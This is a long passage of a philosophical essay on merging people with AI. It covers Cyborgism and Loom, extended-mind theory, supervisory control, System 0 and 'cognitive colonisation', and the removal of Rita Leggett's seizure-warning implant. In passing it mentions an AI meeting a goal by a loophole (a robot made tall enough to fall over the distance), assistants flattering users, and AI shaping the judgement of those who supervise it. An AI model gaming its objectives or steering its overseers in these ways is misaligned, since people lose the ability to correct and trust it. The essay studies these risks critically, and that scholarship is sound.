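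AI companies treat these traits as faults to correct. *Cyborgism* proposes leaving them alone and having a person supply what is missing. The person's main tool is Loom, a program that displays several continuations of a text as branches of a tree. She reads them, drops the bad ones, continues from a good one and can go back to any earlier fork. For the person to count as in control, the essay requires her to be "the only one steering", not just the most powerful party.

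In an appendix, a researcher who writes under the name Janus describes working this way. Janus usually generated fewer than five continuations at a time but sometimes more than 100, and rarely went further than a paragraph before choosing again. The largest tree had about 10,000 pages, and its longest branch had about 300. Janus wrote few of the words and steered mostly by selection. Choosing one of five continuations supplies at most about 2.3 bits of information, and choosing one of 100 supplies at most about 6.6. A paragraph of English contains several hundred bits by common estimates, so the model and chance supply nearly all the detail. The person supplies direction, and many small choices over 300 pages can greatly change the text.

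The essay is frank about what could go wrong:

- Most of the evidence that the method works is anecdotal. Janus reports that GPT-3, the model used, gave little direct help with alignment research.
- Tools that help safety researchers think would also help people who are making AI more powerful. The essay considers this its weakest point and accepts that researchers might have to keep the tools secret or abandon the project.
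- A system usually becomes more useful as it does more by itself. A missile that steers itself hits its target more often than one that somebody can only aim well. Developers will also be tempted to record a person's choices and train a machine to make them.
- Researchers might build a system in which the human is not really the source of the goals, because nobody has a precise account of what being the source involves.

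Most later AI systems do not fit the proposal. It excludes even the chat assistants of 2023, because training a model to be helpful gives it something like preferences, which affect the work in ways the user can't see. It more clearly excludes agents, because someone who gives an agent a task and returns an hour later is using what the essay calls a genie, a system that takes an order and works out how to carry it out. She can regain some of the steering by asking to approve every step, but a system with trained preferences still selects which steps to offer her. The proposal describes a real way of working with AI, but it depends on a kind of model few people now use.

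### Influence in both directions

Even a base model's text may influence the person steering the model. Janus reports that the questions and revelations in the generated texts "filled my mind even when I was away from the machine". A reader who had used a similar method described losing the sense of a barrier between the text and their own thoughts, much as a video game player stops noticing the controller. The reader warned that this leaves people open to being hurt by what the characters say. Janus had also experienced this loss of a barrier and had designed interfaces to produce it.

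Janus's reply is that seeing several continuations side by side weakens the effect, because it shows how arbitrary each one is. This is a good practical answer, but a chat assistant that gives one fluent reply lacks this safeguard. Musk, who thinks people send information to machines more slowly than they receive it, could also reply that a device that sped up only the sending would let a person correct the AI more often without giving the AI any new way to influence her. But many developers want interfaces that can also write to the brain, and Mikhail Shapiro, another co-founder of Merge Labs, told Core Memory that ultrasound could potentially modulate brain activity as well as read it.

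### The slow human part

In the Wait But Why interviews with Musk, Urban also raised the concern that a computer would still think far faster than a person, even with a perfect connection. Musk replied that more bandwidth would not solve every problem but was "directionally correct".

Readers of *Cyborgism* made the objection more precise with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a machine takes over a fraction *p* of a job and does that part *s* times as fast, the whole job speeds up by a factor of 1/((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*). However fast the machine becomes, this factor cannot exceed 1/(1 − *p*). Delegating half the work can at most double the speed, and delegating nine-tenths can at most multiply it by ten.

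Suppose a job takes a person ten hours, and an AI takes over nine of them and works 100 times as fast. The AI finishes its share in under six minutes, but the person still needs an hour for hers. If the AI could do her share too, the whole job would take six minutes. A rival who removed the person would work about eleven times as fast as one who kept her, and the advantage would grow as the AI improved. A brain implant shortens the time she spends telling the AI what she wants, but not the time she needs to work out what that is.

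One supporter conceded that unaided AI would eventually win this race, but thought better tools could keep people in it for longer. Another pointed out that the same limit slows down a human-AI pair that means harm. Removing the person gets the work done faster, but if she spends her hour deciding what the job should achieve, it also changes the job. A competitor who is paid for speed may not mind. Competition may also push people into merging. Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026) reports that Silicon Valley investors expect people to be willing, and "perhaps compelled", to augment their brains. The same pressure could later make employers drop the human.

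### Belonging to a person and being under her control

The third step of the merging argument fails for parts that people already have. A man with a compulsion may wash his hands forty times a day while believing they are clean. A new mother may have intrusive thoughts of dropping her baby, which horrify her and which she can't stop at will. His urge and her thoughts arise in their own brains, with no other agent involved, but neither person controls them. People also commonly control things that aren't part of them, such as a hired car.

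In a milder example from Wait But Why, Urban describes the limbic system making someone eat a ninth sweet in a row while the rational part of the brain watches in horror. Yet Musk models merging on these layers, saying the AI would relate to the cortex as the cortex does to the limbic system. That puts the AI in the role of the planner and the person's present reasoning in the role of her appetites. A defender could reply that the cortex spends much of its time working out how to satisfy the appetites, so the AI would serve the person in the same way. But the cortex also overrules appetites, and the comparison gives no reason to think an AI would never overrule its user.

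Supporters could instead count something as part of a person only if she endorses it and can govern it. That would make the third step true by definition, but the second step would then need much more than bandwidth, because a fast connection does not guarantee that she endorses the AI or can govern it. Supporters could also point out that people manage compulsions indirectly, through treatment or by avoiding triggers, and might manage an AI through its settings. This is reasonable, but it requires a person who stands apart from the AI and judges it, which merging was meant to make unnecessary.

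A person who feels that the AI is part of her could find that judgement harder. Urban and the technologist Ramez Naam imagined an interface that delivers facts so smoothly that the user cannot tell whether they came from the cloud or from her own memory. Urban also worried that a hacker could change someone's thoughts or vote and "you wouldn't know it ever happened". If every answer feels like the user's own idea, she loses one of the cues that would prompt her to check it.

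### Control of the AI and control of the world

Advocates of merging with AI often move from one kind of control to another. Hyperdimensional's *Humanity's Next Leap* suggests that people may need to fuse with machines to keep their collective grasp on the world. This claim is about what people and AI can do together, and it leaves open whether the person directs the AI within each pair.

Suppose a minister and her AI together control a country's electricity grid and run it better than anyone has before. If the AI frames every choice and she always agrees, she may still have little control over the AI. By contrast, a writer who steers a base model paragraph by paragraph has a good deal of control over the model but almost none over the world.

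If the AI usually got its way in each of Musk's billions of symbiotes, power would be spread widely, but people would not be deciding the future. And if a few companies supplied all the AIs, one software update could push billions of pairs in the same direction. Even if each person controlled her own AI perfectly, that would not be enough to give humanity collective control. A reader of *Cyborgism* objected that humanity cannot lose control of AI because it has never acted as a single agent, and gave climate change and nuclear weapons as examples of dangers it does not control. Operators can control coal-fired power stations and switch them off, but that has not given people collective control of the climate.

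## The view that control from outside fails when AI takes part in the thinking

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists agree with the advocates of merging that AI can become part of how a person thinks, but they find this worrying. The advocates hope that a closely integrated AI will need no supervision. These critics think a person can supervise an AI only while she is separate from it, which becomes harder as the AI takes a larger part in her thinking. Most don't conclude that people should give up control. Some want checks that continue long after a person adopts a system, and others want to design the person and the AI as a single unit.

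### Automatic trust and supervision

The difficulty comes from the trust-and-glue condition, which requires that a person accept a device's output more or less automatically. The better a device meets this condition, the less the person supervises it.

Clark (2015), in *What 'Extended Me' Knows*, presents a version of this as a dilemma about knowledge. Duncan Pritchard had praised Otto, the man with Alzheimer's disease, for noticing that his memory was failing and choosing a notebook to make up for it. He thought this care helped to explain why Otto knows where the museum is and isn't just lucky to be right. Clark replies that he and Chalmers deliberately left such awareness out of the story, because people don't normally inspect their memory. The notebook looks like external equipment if Otto treats it as something that needs care, but it is hard to credit him with knowledge if he takes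 no care. Parsell (2006) similarly holds that information a person cross-checks a great deal is not part of a mental process, because it is unlike the flow of information inside a head.

This need not worry a user who checks her assistant's answers, since she probably doesn't care whether the assistant counts as part of her mind. But checking every sentence would use up most of the time the assistant saves, so she has a strong reason to stop checking.

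In *Taking iPhone Seriously*, Record and Miller report Clark's concession that Otto's notebook would no longer straightforwardly count as part of his mind if he became suspicious and began double-checking it. A memory that Otto doubted would still be his. Clark thinks this difference rarely matters because people seldom need to check things like the notebook, but Record and Miller think people need to check them all the time. They argue that a driver navigating by phone should not simply trust the route, and has more reason to check it when more is at stake. They conclude that automatic trust should not be a condition for counting something as part of a person's mind, and they also reject the extended mind thesis.

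They also mention a reply that Clark could have made. People doubt hazy memories but still count them as part of their minds, so perhaps they can treat a notebook the same way. If so, a device can be part of a person's mind even if the person still checks it. This reply removes the contradiction, but redefining what counts as part of a mind does not help a user who has stopped checking.

### Oliveira's fourth condition

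Oliveira, who proposed adding "maintainability" to the trust-and-glue conditions, starts by noting that Clark and Chalmers did not discuss who applies the conditions or how often, though they seem to assume that the human does. If people apply the conditions only when they start using a device, their control is limited to that moment. Nothing guarantees that they can keep judging the device once it has become part of their thinking.

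This hardly matters for a notebook, which stays as Otto left it unless somebody tampers with it. But an AI system is active, and may change its user's preferences or pursue a goal in a way she never intended. Oliveira cites an experiment by the researcher David Ha in which an AI could redesign the body of a simulated two-legged robot that had to get from one point to another. The AI made the robot so tall that it could cover the distance by falling over, which met the goal as written. A system that meets the conditions for joining someone's mind could later surprise her in a similar way.

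Maintainability therefore requires the human to keep checking whether the device is reliable, trustworthy and accessible for as long as the two are coupled. If it fails on any of these, she must remove it, which ends the coupled system. Oliveira insists that the biological part must keep the "upper hand" throughout.

A reviewer of the paper asked what would happen if the AI did the maintaining. This could easily happen. The woman who asked her assistant whether she relied on it too much had given it that job. Oliveira replies that the AI must be subordinate to the human even in its algorithms, and must have a switch-off mechanism before anyone couples with it. Oliveira also advises people to put off forming such systems until they understand AI better, though this advice comes late for anyone who already consults an assistant all day.

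Oliveira's reply protects a person's ability to switch the assistant off, but not their judgement about whether to do so. A switch installed at the start may still work ten years later, but the person deciding whether to use it will have been getting the assistant's advice all that time.

The condition is also hard to reconcile with the other three. Taken literally, it requires constant evaluation, which would end the automatic acceptance that, at least on Clark's account, made the device part of her mind. Occasional evaluation would leave that acceptance in place. For example, she might accept the assistant's corrections to her letters without a thought all month, then spend an afternoon checking fifty of them. On this milder reading, maintainability is a sensible requirement, but she still needs something to compare the corrections with.

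### Monitoring without noticing

People do not continually supervise their own memory, and we do not normally say they have lost control of it. If unsupervised memory is acceptable, it is not obvious why an unsupervised assistant should be alarming.

Clark suggests that people do monitor their memory, but without being aware of it. On the theory he favours, the brain constantly predicts sensory input and corrects its predictions when they are wrong. It also estimates how reliable each source is at the moment, so it gives less weight to sight in fog, for instance. Clark illustrates this by adapting a story of Pritchard's about a woman who reads the temperature from a broken thermometer, unaware that a hidden helper keeps adjusting the room to match. If the helper takes Wednesdays off, the woman's brain may gradually learn to ignore the thermometer on those days, even if she never consciously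 thinks about its reliability. Otto's brain could track his notebook's reliability in the same way, while Otto simply trusted the notebook.

This is a good reason to think that automatic trust and some kind of supervision can coexist. But the brain can learn this way only if errors have consequences it can detect. A driver soon trusts a navigation app less if it sends her to the wrong street. She may get poor advice about a difficult colleague for years without finding out, because she never sees how a different reply to the colleague would have turned out.

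Conscious checks have a similar limit. Clark mentions a user noticing that a calculator's result is far from their rough estimate, but this check works only for someone who can still make the estimate. People also decide what to hand to a machine partly by judging their own abilities, and *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure* (2025) notes that these judgements can be wrong.

Clark adds that tools can do some of the monitoring. Some airport scanners occasionally show a false image of a suspicious object to keep operators attentive. A chat assistant could similarly make an occasional deliberate mistake and then tell users whether they had caught it. This might keep them alert to factual errors, but the company that runs the assistant would choose the mistakes, and it would be unlikely to test users on advice that benefits the company, such as advice to keep subscribing.

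### System 0

All these checks begin once the person has output to check. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman popularised the division of thinking into a fast, intuitive System 1 and a slow, analytical System 2. *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a System 0, an artificial layer that processes information before it reaches the other two.

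One of them, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, describes the idea's origin in the Communications of the ACM article *Can AI Expand the Human Mind*. He and a colleague were looking for a place to have dinner in Los Angeles, and Google Maps showed each of them very different restaurants. Each was free to choose, but only from a list the software had already tailored to the phone's owner.

System 0 consists of all the AI systems that interact with a given person, within the limits of what she can take in. *Before You Think* (Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of the AI summaries in Google's search results, which do part of the user's searching and also select what is brought to her attention. The paper contrasts System 0 with the "System 3" of the researchers Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave, in which a person consults an AI and may then adopt its answer unchecked. Ganapini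 and colleagues think System 3 leaves out the filtering that happens before she has formulated a question.

If this view is right, checking answers carefully is not enough, because it cannot reveal an option that the user never saw. Suppose the woman with the assistant looks online for articles about whether to give it up. If another AI system has ranked them by what kept her reading in the past, she is checking one filtered selection against another.

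Newspaper editors also filter what people see, but Ganapini and colleagues reply that a newspaper offers all its readers the same selection and doesn't adjust it to each one's reactions. Riva's story supports them. He noticed the filter by looking at someone else's phone, which also suggests that comparing phones with other people could be a simple remedy.

It is less clear that the filter is part of the mind. The philosopher Tyler Brooke-Wilson told Communications of the ACM that he would prefer a name like "System Beta", to show that it operates outside human cognition. The psychologist Julian Jara-Ettinger pointed out that people without System 2 would have a fundamentally different kind of mind, and doubted that people who don't use ChatGPT are so different from those who do. Ganapini and colleagues suggest experiments that take AI support away and measure how much people's performance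 drops and how surprised they are. These experiments would measure dependence well, but a short-sighted person also does worse without her glasses, and few people would call them part of her mind. Either way, the filter can hide options from the person using it.

Ganapini and colleagues call the case that worries them most "cognitive colonization". It has four conditions:

- The person has absorbed the system into her habits of thought and treats the resulting judgements as her own.
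- Outsiders set the criteria that shape its output.
- She cannot see those criteria when she uses it.
- She would reject its output if she reflected on it.

They present this as a theoretical idea that researchers have not yet isolated in experiments. They argue that if it happens, vigilance alone will not be enough, because the person is not aware of any outside authority to refuse. All four conditions matter. For example, a translation system whose maker profits only when it translates well serves an outside interest, but its user would probably endorse the result.

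They also consider the objection that AI cannot threaten a person from within if it is really part of her. They answer that intuition also produces prejudices people would disown on reflection, yet nobody concludes that intuition belongs to someone else. But they think intuition is native to a person because it grew with her brain and body, while AI is only integrated. They compare AI to a naturalised citizen, who is fully a citizen but became one by a different route.

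Comparing an assistant to a naturalised citizen and memory to a native-born one gives little reason to trust the assistant less, since a naturalised citizen deserves no more suspicion than anyone else. Convictions in a person's own brain can also be untrustworthy. Someone raised in a cult, for example, may hold convictions that serve its leader. A better reason to treat an assistant differently from memory is that a company can keep changing the assistant after a person has come to rely on it, while nobody can update her memory overnight.

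### The influenced checker

The last condition for colonisation depends on what the person would endorse on reflection, but AI may have influenced that reflection as well. Suppose the woman reviews her assistant by asking whether its advice fits her values. If a year of conversations has changed her values, she needs to check them too. The standard she uses for that may also come partly from the assistant, and so on.

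She cannot end this regress by finding a checker whom nothing has influenced. People get their standards from parents, teachers and friends, so if control required standards free of all influence, nobody would ever have controlled anything, even without AI. The philosopher Cornelius Castoriadis, quoted in Cavalli's *How To Protect Human Autonomy In An Age Of AI*, called the idea of autonomy as freedom from all outside influence "a philosophical fantasy". Cavalli finds a similar regress in attempts to define autonomy, where each requirement brings in another.

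It is more reasonable to require that the check be independent of the system under review. A friend who has never used the assistant has her own biases, but they probably differ from the assistant's. Suppose the assistant gives bad advice in ten cases out of a hundred, and the friend notices half of them. The woman may read more carefully than her friend and still notice none, if all ten rest on an assumption she picked up from the assistant. Friends also become less useful as checks if they all use the same assistant.

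Cavalli accepts that people will always be open to influence and focuses on who gets to arrange it. Cavalli would protect the surroundings in which people form their preferences, rather than an inner self that was never independent. Companies that deploy AI would have to show that it does not undermine people's agency.

### Regulating the person and the AI together

Rosenberg (2026), a virtual-reality pioneer, describes the same influence in terms of control theory. A tool such as a bicycle takes in a person's effort and amplifies it. A wearable assistant would also observe how its user reacts and adjust what it says next, forming a feedback loop around her. Rosenberg thinks it would then be unclear whether the user, the AI or the company was in control. He would forbid using such loops to talk people into anything they had not explicitly asked for help with. Good teachers also watch their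 pupils' reactions and adjust what they say, so the problem is who chooses the goal, not the loop itself.

Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou (2026), in *Position*, argue that constraining AI from outside cannot by itself make it safe once it helps to direct people's attention and frame their choices. In their view, alignment should apply to the person and the AI together. They call their approach "co-regulation" because each continually shapes the other's thinking and neither fully controls the result. The person sets goals, interprets the context and makes value judgements, while the AI finds patterns, estimates probabilities and explores alternatives.

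They want AI systems to justify their answers, signal uncertainty, draw on diverse sources and prompt users to verify when the stakes are high. *System 0* (Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues, 2025) makes the related proposal that AI should sometimes disagree productively with its users, to counter its tendency to flatter them. These are good ideas, but most would also help someone who regarded the AI as entirely separate from herself.

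It is harder to say when co-regulation is working. One measure that Gutoreva and colleagues suggest is the mutual information between the person's decisions and the AI's:

*I*(*H*;*A*) = *S*(*H*) − *S*(*H*|*A*)

Here *S*(*H*) is the uncertainty about what the human will choose, and *S*(*H*|*A*) is the uncertainty that remains once the AI's choice is known. Suppose a woman says yes to half of all proposals, so her choice has one bit of uncertainty. If she always follows her assistant, no uncertainty remains and the mutual information is one bit. It is also one bit if the assistant always copies her, or if she always does the opposite of what it suggests. Mutual information measures how closely the two choices are connected, but not which one influences the other.

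They also suggest measuring how far people's conclusions diverge from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. This comes closer to measuring independence, but a stubborn person who rejects good advice would score well, so the measure also has to account for accuracy. Wharton Executive Education (2026) points out that deferring to AI can be entirely rational on well-defined tasks where it is more accurate than people.

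Gutoreva and colleagues cite research that distinguishes delegating the wrong amount from delegating the wrong tasks. Suppose an assistant would do better than its user on 60 tasks out of 100 and worse on the other 40. If the user delegates 60 tasks at random, she delegates the right amount, but on average she gives away 24 tasks that she would have done better and keeps 24 that the assistant would have done better, so 48 tasks go to the wrong party.

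Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet directly validated their framework or System 0 empirically, and that finding a way to measure co-regulation is still "an open challenge". A person and an AI may influence each other continuously only with sustained use or on certain tasks, and conclusions about chatbots may not hold for AI agents. Biempica (2026) proposes ways to measure how a person and an AI change each other's reasoning, including how long the effects persist. Such tests could show whether co-regulation differs in practice from using a well-designed tool.

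### The defence of supervisory control

Engineers worried about people relying too much on machines long before chat assistants existed. In 2000, the human-factors researcher Raja Parasuraman and his colleagues proposed choosing a suitable level of automation for each task and helping operators trust the machine only as much as its reliability justified. On this view, better design can restore a complacent operator to her supervisory role.

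Gutoreva and colleagues give two reasons why control from outside no longer works. AI agents now carry out long, multi-step tasks and may disrupt a person's supervision before she can restore it. They also argue that the hierarchy of supervisor and machine collapses when the machine changes the strategies the person would use to supervise it.

The argument about agents is good, but it has little to do with AI becoming part of the self. An agent that works unobserved for hours is still a machine separate from its operator. Its makers can supervise it with ordinary methods, such as keeping records, limiting its permissions and making it stop for approval.

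The point about strategies applies better to the woman with the assistant, but "collapses" is too strong. Automation also changes how pilots fly, yet an airline can test them in a simulator with the autopilot off. The woman could draft some letters without her assistant and ask a friend to compare them with the ones she wrote with it. She would learn something about her writing, though the comparison might not reveal a change in what she wants to say.

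Co-regulation also needs supervision from outside. Somebody has to decide which tasks the person should keep, how much uncertainty the AI should signal and whether the pair is doing well. The pair cannot decide this alone if the AI has influenced what the person counts as doing well. Gutoreva and colleagues address their design principles to engineers and governance bodies, who would be regulating the pair from outside.

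## The view that a device can become part of the person

The critics of outside control think a person must keep reviewing any AI that takes part in her thinking. Other philosophers also start from the idea that a device can be part of someone's mind, but ask what this means for everyone else. If they are right, a company that disables the device may be injuring its user as well as withdrawing a product. The off-switch argument depends on the assumption that switching off a machine wrongs nobody, which would then be false even if the machine feels nothing.

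### From damaged property to assault

In *The Ethics of Extended Cognition* (2016), Carter and Palermos define personal assault as intentional harm to a part of a person that is responsible for her mental and other faculties. They add, from the extended mind thesis, that external devices can make up part of those faculties once the person has properly integrated them. They conclude that deliberately damaging such a device is plausibly an assault on her.

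Carter and Palermos's definition draws on a British legal precedent under which bodily injury includes injury to the organs, nerves and brain, as the parts "responsible for his mental and other faculties". They think this wording leaves room for non-biological parts. The judges almost certainly had only biological parts in mind, as Carter and Palermos more or less admit.

One test for whether a device counts as part of a person is whether the two continuously affect each other. Phone numbers stored in a handset fail this test because they guide the caller but her thinking doesn't change them. Pen and paper pass when someone uses them to work through a hard calculation, since each line she writes affects what she thinks and writes next. Unlike Clark's conditions, the test does not require automatic trust, so an AI assistant could pass even if its user argued with every suggestion it made.

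Carter and Palermos's main example is Neil Harbisson, an artist who was born unable to see colour. He wears an "eyeborg", a device anchored in his skull that turns colours into sounds. In 2004 he persuaded the UK passport agency to let him wear it in his photograph by arguing that it was part of his body. In 2012 police officers at a demonstration thought he was filming them and tried to pull it off his head. Carter and Palermos imagine that the officers had damaged the device and scrambled his perception of colour while leaving his biological body untouched. They think that calling this property damage would be mere prejudice in favour of biology.

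The example is persuasive partly because the device is fixed to a man's head, and most people would object to pulling it off whatever they thought about the mind. Another of Carter and Palermos's examples is a harder test of their view. A hacker's malware ruins two laptops, one new and the other two years old. The owner of the older one has arranged its folders, shortcuts and settings so he can work fluently. Their argument implies that the hacker has assaulted only him. He has clearly lost more than the other owner, but it is much less obvious that the hacker has attacked his person.

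Carter and Palermos respond to the objection that the user can buy another laptop and restore his files. By that reasoning, they argue, once bionic limbs work as well as natural ones, an attack that destroyed someone's arm would count only as property damage, because the arm could be replaced. They accept that backups make the hardware matter less for now. But an attack on the backup, or on the user's online account, could then injure him instead, so they think companies such as Google and Apple may owe their users more than people have assumed.

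They present this as an idea worth taking seriously and cite no court that has adopted it. The closest case they find is *Riley v. California* (2014), in which the US Supreme Court overturned a conviction because police had searched an arrested man's phone without a warrant. Chief Justice John Roberts wrote that a visitor from Mars might mistake phones for part of the human body. But the case was about privacy, and Roberts was speaking figuratively.

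### The user's switch and other people's switches

Carter and Palermos describe assault as requiring that the victim has not consented. Someone who turns off her own device consents, so she is still free to do it. Treating the device as part of her even makes this freedom more secure, because her rights over a part of herself do not depend on a contract, as a customer's rights over a product do. It does not help her decide wisely whether to turn the device off.

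On this view, other people have less discretion over a device once it is part of someone. A company that makes an artificial hip has no right to take it back from a patient who is walking on it, and the maker or legal owner of an integrated device would be in a similar position. A government would need the same kind of justification to disable the device as it needs to use physical force against a citizen. Such justifications exist, since police may restrain a violent person, but having built the device or owning it would not be one.

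The argument covers fewer shutdowns than it first seems to. Carter and Palermos's definition requires intentional harm, and a company that closes a service to save money usually foresees the harm to its users but does not intend it. Disabling a device also differs from ceasing to maintain it. A duty not to damage someone's eyes does not include a duty to supply her with eye drops for life. If a company owes its users continued service, that duty needs another basis, such as a promise or the company's having encouraged them to depend on the service.

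In *The Right to Mental Integrity*, Cassinadri (2025) proposes protecting the extended mind, but giving stronger protection to the mind within the living body when a device manipulates its user. This would give outsiders a reason to stop a manipulative assistant even after it had become part of someone's thinking. They would first have to show that it was manipulating the user, who might sincerely disagree.

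### Updates and private records

Companies change their products far more often than they destroy them. Clowes and colleagues quote a strict rule from Vold and Hernández-Orallo, under which a manufacturer needs informed consent to make any update to a device that extends someone's mind, to discontinue it, or to access its data. On a strict reading of the extended mind thesis, modifying the device is comparable to modifying the brain.

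Clowes and colleagues doubt that such a strict rule would work. They imagine a fan who relies on a display that supplies facts about women's basketball. If the manufacturer quietly corrects an error, it has changed one of her beliefs without asking, but she would probably be annoyed if it had left the error in. A security update is harder to judge because it may disrupt the way she works, but without it a hacker could do more harm. Her consent may also mean little, since a device that depends on online services can stop working if she refuses the update.

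They also ask what happens if Otto moves his notebook online. Anyone with access to the file could then find out what he believes without going near him. Palermos has proposed that only the person whose mind a resource extends should have access to it. But many people may rely on the same public resource, such as Wikipedia, which is reliable partly because many people check it. A company would also have to find out which files were part of someone's mind, which might require monitoring how she used them.

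The same problem arises when a company considers switching off a product. The company can't tell from the product alone whether withdrawing it would injure a particular customer, because that depends on how she uses it in her thinking. It could ask her, but people often don't realize how much they rely on something until it stops working.

### Ownership of a neuroprosthesis

A neuroprosthesis is a device that replaces or supports a function of the nervous system. A company may control the software and spare parts for a device inside the user's body, and some users have suddenly lost access to their devices. Karina Vold and Xinyuan Liao examine what this means for the extended mind in a chapter of Heinrichs, Beck and Friedrich's *Neuro-ProsthEthics* (2024). Philosophers have often held that a resource must in some sense belong to a person to be part of her mind. A device that someone else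 can withdraw seems to fail this condition.

If a company's power to cut a user off from her device meant the device was not part of her, the company could escape any duty to treat it as part of her just by keeping that power. Vold and Liao still count neuroprostheses as part of the user's cognitive system. They find several faults in the ownership condition and propose "co-ownership" to describe how such devices work.

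Co-ownership fits the facts better than sole ownership by the user or the maker, but it doesn't by itself determine who may switch the device off. Co-owners can divide decisions in many ways. For example, the user might decide when the device runs, and the maker might decide how to repair a security flaw, with neither able to end the arrangement without notice. The maker would still have to pay for its share, which it couldn't do if it went bankrupt.

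### The woman who lost her seizure warnings

This happened to Rita Leggett, an Australian woman with lifelong epilepsy. In November 2010, aged 49, she received an implant made by NeuroVista, a Seattle company. She was one of 15 patients in the device's first human trial, which tested whether it was safe and could predict seizures that drugs had failed to control.

Electrodes on the surface of her brain recorded its activity, and a unit in her chest sent the recordings to a device she carried. Researchers tuned the software to her brain signals. A red light came on about 15 minutes before a predicted seizure. The implant did not stimulate her brain, so she still decided what to do about each warning. The New Yorker article *Do Brain Implants Change Your Identity?* reports that she took medication when the light came on and no longer had seizures.

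*Embodiment and Estrangement* (Gilbert, Cook and colleagues, 2017) reports interviews with six of the patients about how the implant had affected them. Leggett is Patient 6 in that paper and patient R in later ones. She said the device had been "like an alien at first" but had gradually become part of her, until "it was me, it became me". With it, she could bathe and bake safely, and make plans without worrying about what might happen. She also felt that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues treat as a possibly distorted view of her abilities. Gilbert first contacted her two years after she had lost the implant, so grief may have affected her memory of it.

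Other patients did not feel this way. Four of the six, including Leggett, said the implant gave them more confidence or control, but one ignored its signals and another became depressed and felt she had no control. Hannah Galvin, another patient, told the New Yorker that it felt as if someone else were inside her head. Her warning light flashed constantly because the implant was correctly predicting as many as a hundred tiny seizures a day. She was very relieved when surgeons removed it. If these devices can become part of a person at all, the same model can become part of one patient and still feel foreign to another.

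NeuroVista ran out of money in 2013, after spending $70 million on the technology and the trial. Participants were advised to have their implants removed because the company would no longer be there to help if a battery ran out, a wire broke or the site became infected. Gilbert told MIT Technology Review that Leggett and her husband tried to buy her implant and offered to remortgage their house (quoted in jmason.ie, 2024). She was the last person in the trial to give hers up.

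The accounts differ on whether she agreed. According to the magazine, she lost the implant "very much against her will", and Cassinadri and Ienca (2024), in *Non-voluntary BCI explantation*, call the removal non-voluntary. But Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues (2025), in *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation*, report that she eventually consented. Both accounts can be true, since she seems to have accepted the operation once she had no way left to keep the device working.

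No one in this story was clearly an assailant. Investors would not put in more money, the company closed, and doctors advised removal for reasons they could defend. Leggett remembered everyone involved as sympathetic, and said they let her keep the implant as long as possible. Yet six years later she wept when the New Yorker's reporter asked about it. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook argue in *How I became myself after merging with a computer* (2023) that the removal robbed her of abilities she had gained with the device.

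Her case also shows how limited a user's control over the switch may be. Leggett could ignore the warnings, and she turned off their beep because it was too loud, but she could not keep the system running by herself. Although one person can usually stop a device, keeping it running may take engineers, surgeons, spare parts and money.

### What patients want when an implant comes out

Vooijs and colleagues reviewed 100 publications relevant to the removal (explantation) of devices implanted in the brain or spinal cord. They found that 83 gave medical complications, most often infection, as a reason for removal, and 44 mentioned faulty hardware. Only 12 touched on the patient's autonomy, explicitly or implicitly, and seven treated identity as an important part of the discussion. Few reported what patients thought about removal.

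These figures count publications, so they do not show how often doctors ignore a patient's wishes. Of the publications, 77 were medical, and a surgeon writing about infections has little reason to discuss identity. Vooijs and colleagues also left out reports on four or fewer cases, which might be more likely to include a patient's own story. Even so, this literature does not show how often patients lose implants they would rather keep.

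Researchers disagree about what they owe participants after a trial ends. Some of those in the review argue that anyone who benefits from an implant should keep access to it, because participants have taken surgical risks for research. Others reply that a duty to provide lifelong support could make some trials too expensive to run. A sponsor could partly meet both concerns by setting money aside, before the first operation, for a limited period of support, though that would still raise the trial's cost.

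Zhao and Lin (2026), in *Consent in flux*, point out that leaving a study and giving up the device are separate decisions. A participant may want to stop supplying data but keep the implant, yet the usual options are to stay in the trial or return to one's earlier condition. They also worry that removal could become the default if payment rules provide for it but not for keeping the device. The Chinese province of Hubei, for example, lists a price of 3,139 yuan for taking out an invasive brain-computer interface.

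### If the person only depends on the device

Many philosophers reject the extended mind thesis, and all of this may sound less convincing to them. *Right to mental integrity and neurotechnologies* describes the thesis as increasingly popular but not dominant. Mary Walker and Robert Sparrow, in another chapter of *Neuro-ProsthEthics*, show that a parallel argument would extend the body too, so a machine that supports someone's breathing could count as part of her body. They think supporters of the extended mind must either explain why the parallel argument fails or accept its consequences.

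Carter and Palermos must also show that whatever takes part in a person's thinking is part of the person. The thesis that thinking can extend beyond the skull does not by itself establish this. Some versions of the thesis do refer to "extended selves", as Baker notes in *Persons and the Extended-Mind Thesis*, but one could accept that a calculation takes place partly on paper and still deny that the paper is part of anyone. Palermos developed the argument further in his 2025 book *Cyborg Rights*, and Capriati (2026) warns in *Review of Cyborg Rights. Extending Cognition, Ethics, and the Law* that it may treat unlike things as the same.

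We can't tell from Leggett's words alone whether the device was part of her. People also say they lost a part of themselves when a husband or wife died, and nobody concludes that the couple were one person. A thing can matter enormously to someone without being part of them. For example, stealing a diabetic's insulin from her fridge gravely wrongs her, even though the insulin isn't part of her.

A chat assistant fits the thesis worse than an implant. It usually runs on a company's computers, and millions of people may use the same model. If the model were part of each user's mind, retiring it could injure millions of people at once, and a single user who refused consent could block a change that all the others wanted. Carter and Palermos's example of the two laptops suggests that what the user has built up herself, such as her saved conversations and settings, is a better candidate. A company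 could let her keep those even when it withdraws the model.

Most of the practical conclusions do not need the thesis. They also follow, sometimes in a weaker form, if the person merely depends on the device:

| Action | If the device is part of her | If she only depends on it |
|---|---|---|
| She switches it off herself | She may | She may |
| A stranger deliberately destroys it | Assault | Property damage, made worse by the harm to her |
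| A surgeon removes an implant | Needs her consent | Needs her consent, because it is surgery |
| A company reads her records | Like reading her mind | A breach of privacy, unless she agreed |
| A company disables it for good | Needs her consent, or a reason strong enough to justify interfering with her person | Needs notice and a good reason, and perhaps a substitute |
| A company stops maintaining it | Unclear | Depends on what it promised and how far it encouraged her reliance |

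The two views differ most when a good substitute exists. If the woman with the assistant merely depends on it, a company does her little harm by moving her and all her records to an equally good one. If the assistant is part of her, replacing it without asking would still wrong her, much as a surgeon would wrong a patient by swapping her healthy kidney for an equally healthy one without asking. Leggett had no comparable device to move to, so she had a serious complaint on either view.

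## What an off switch is worth when the machine influences its holder

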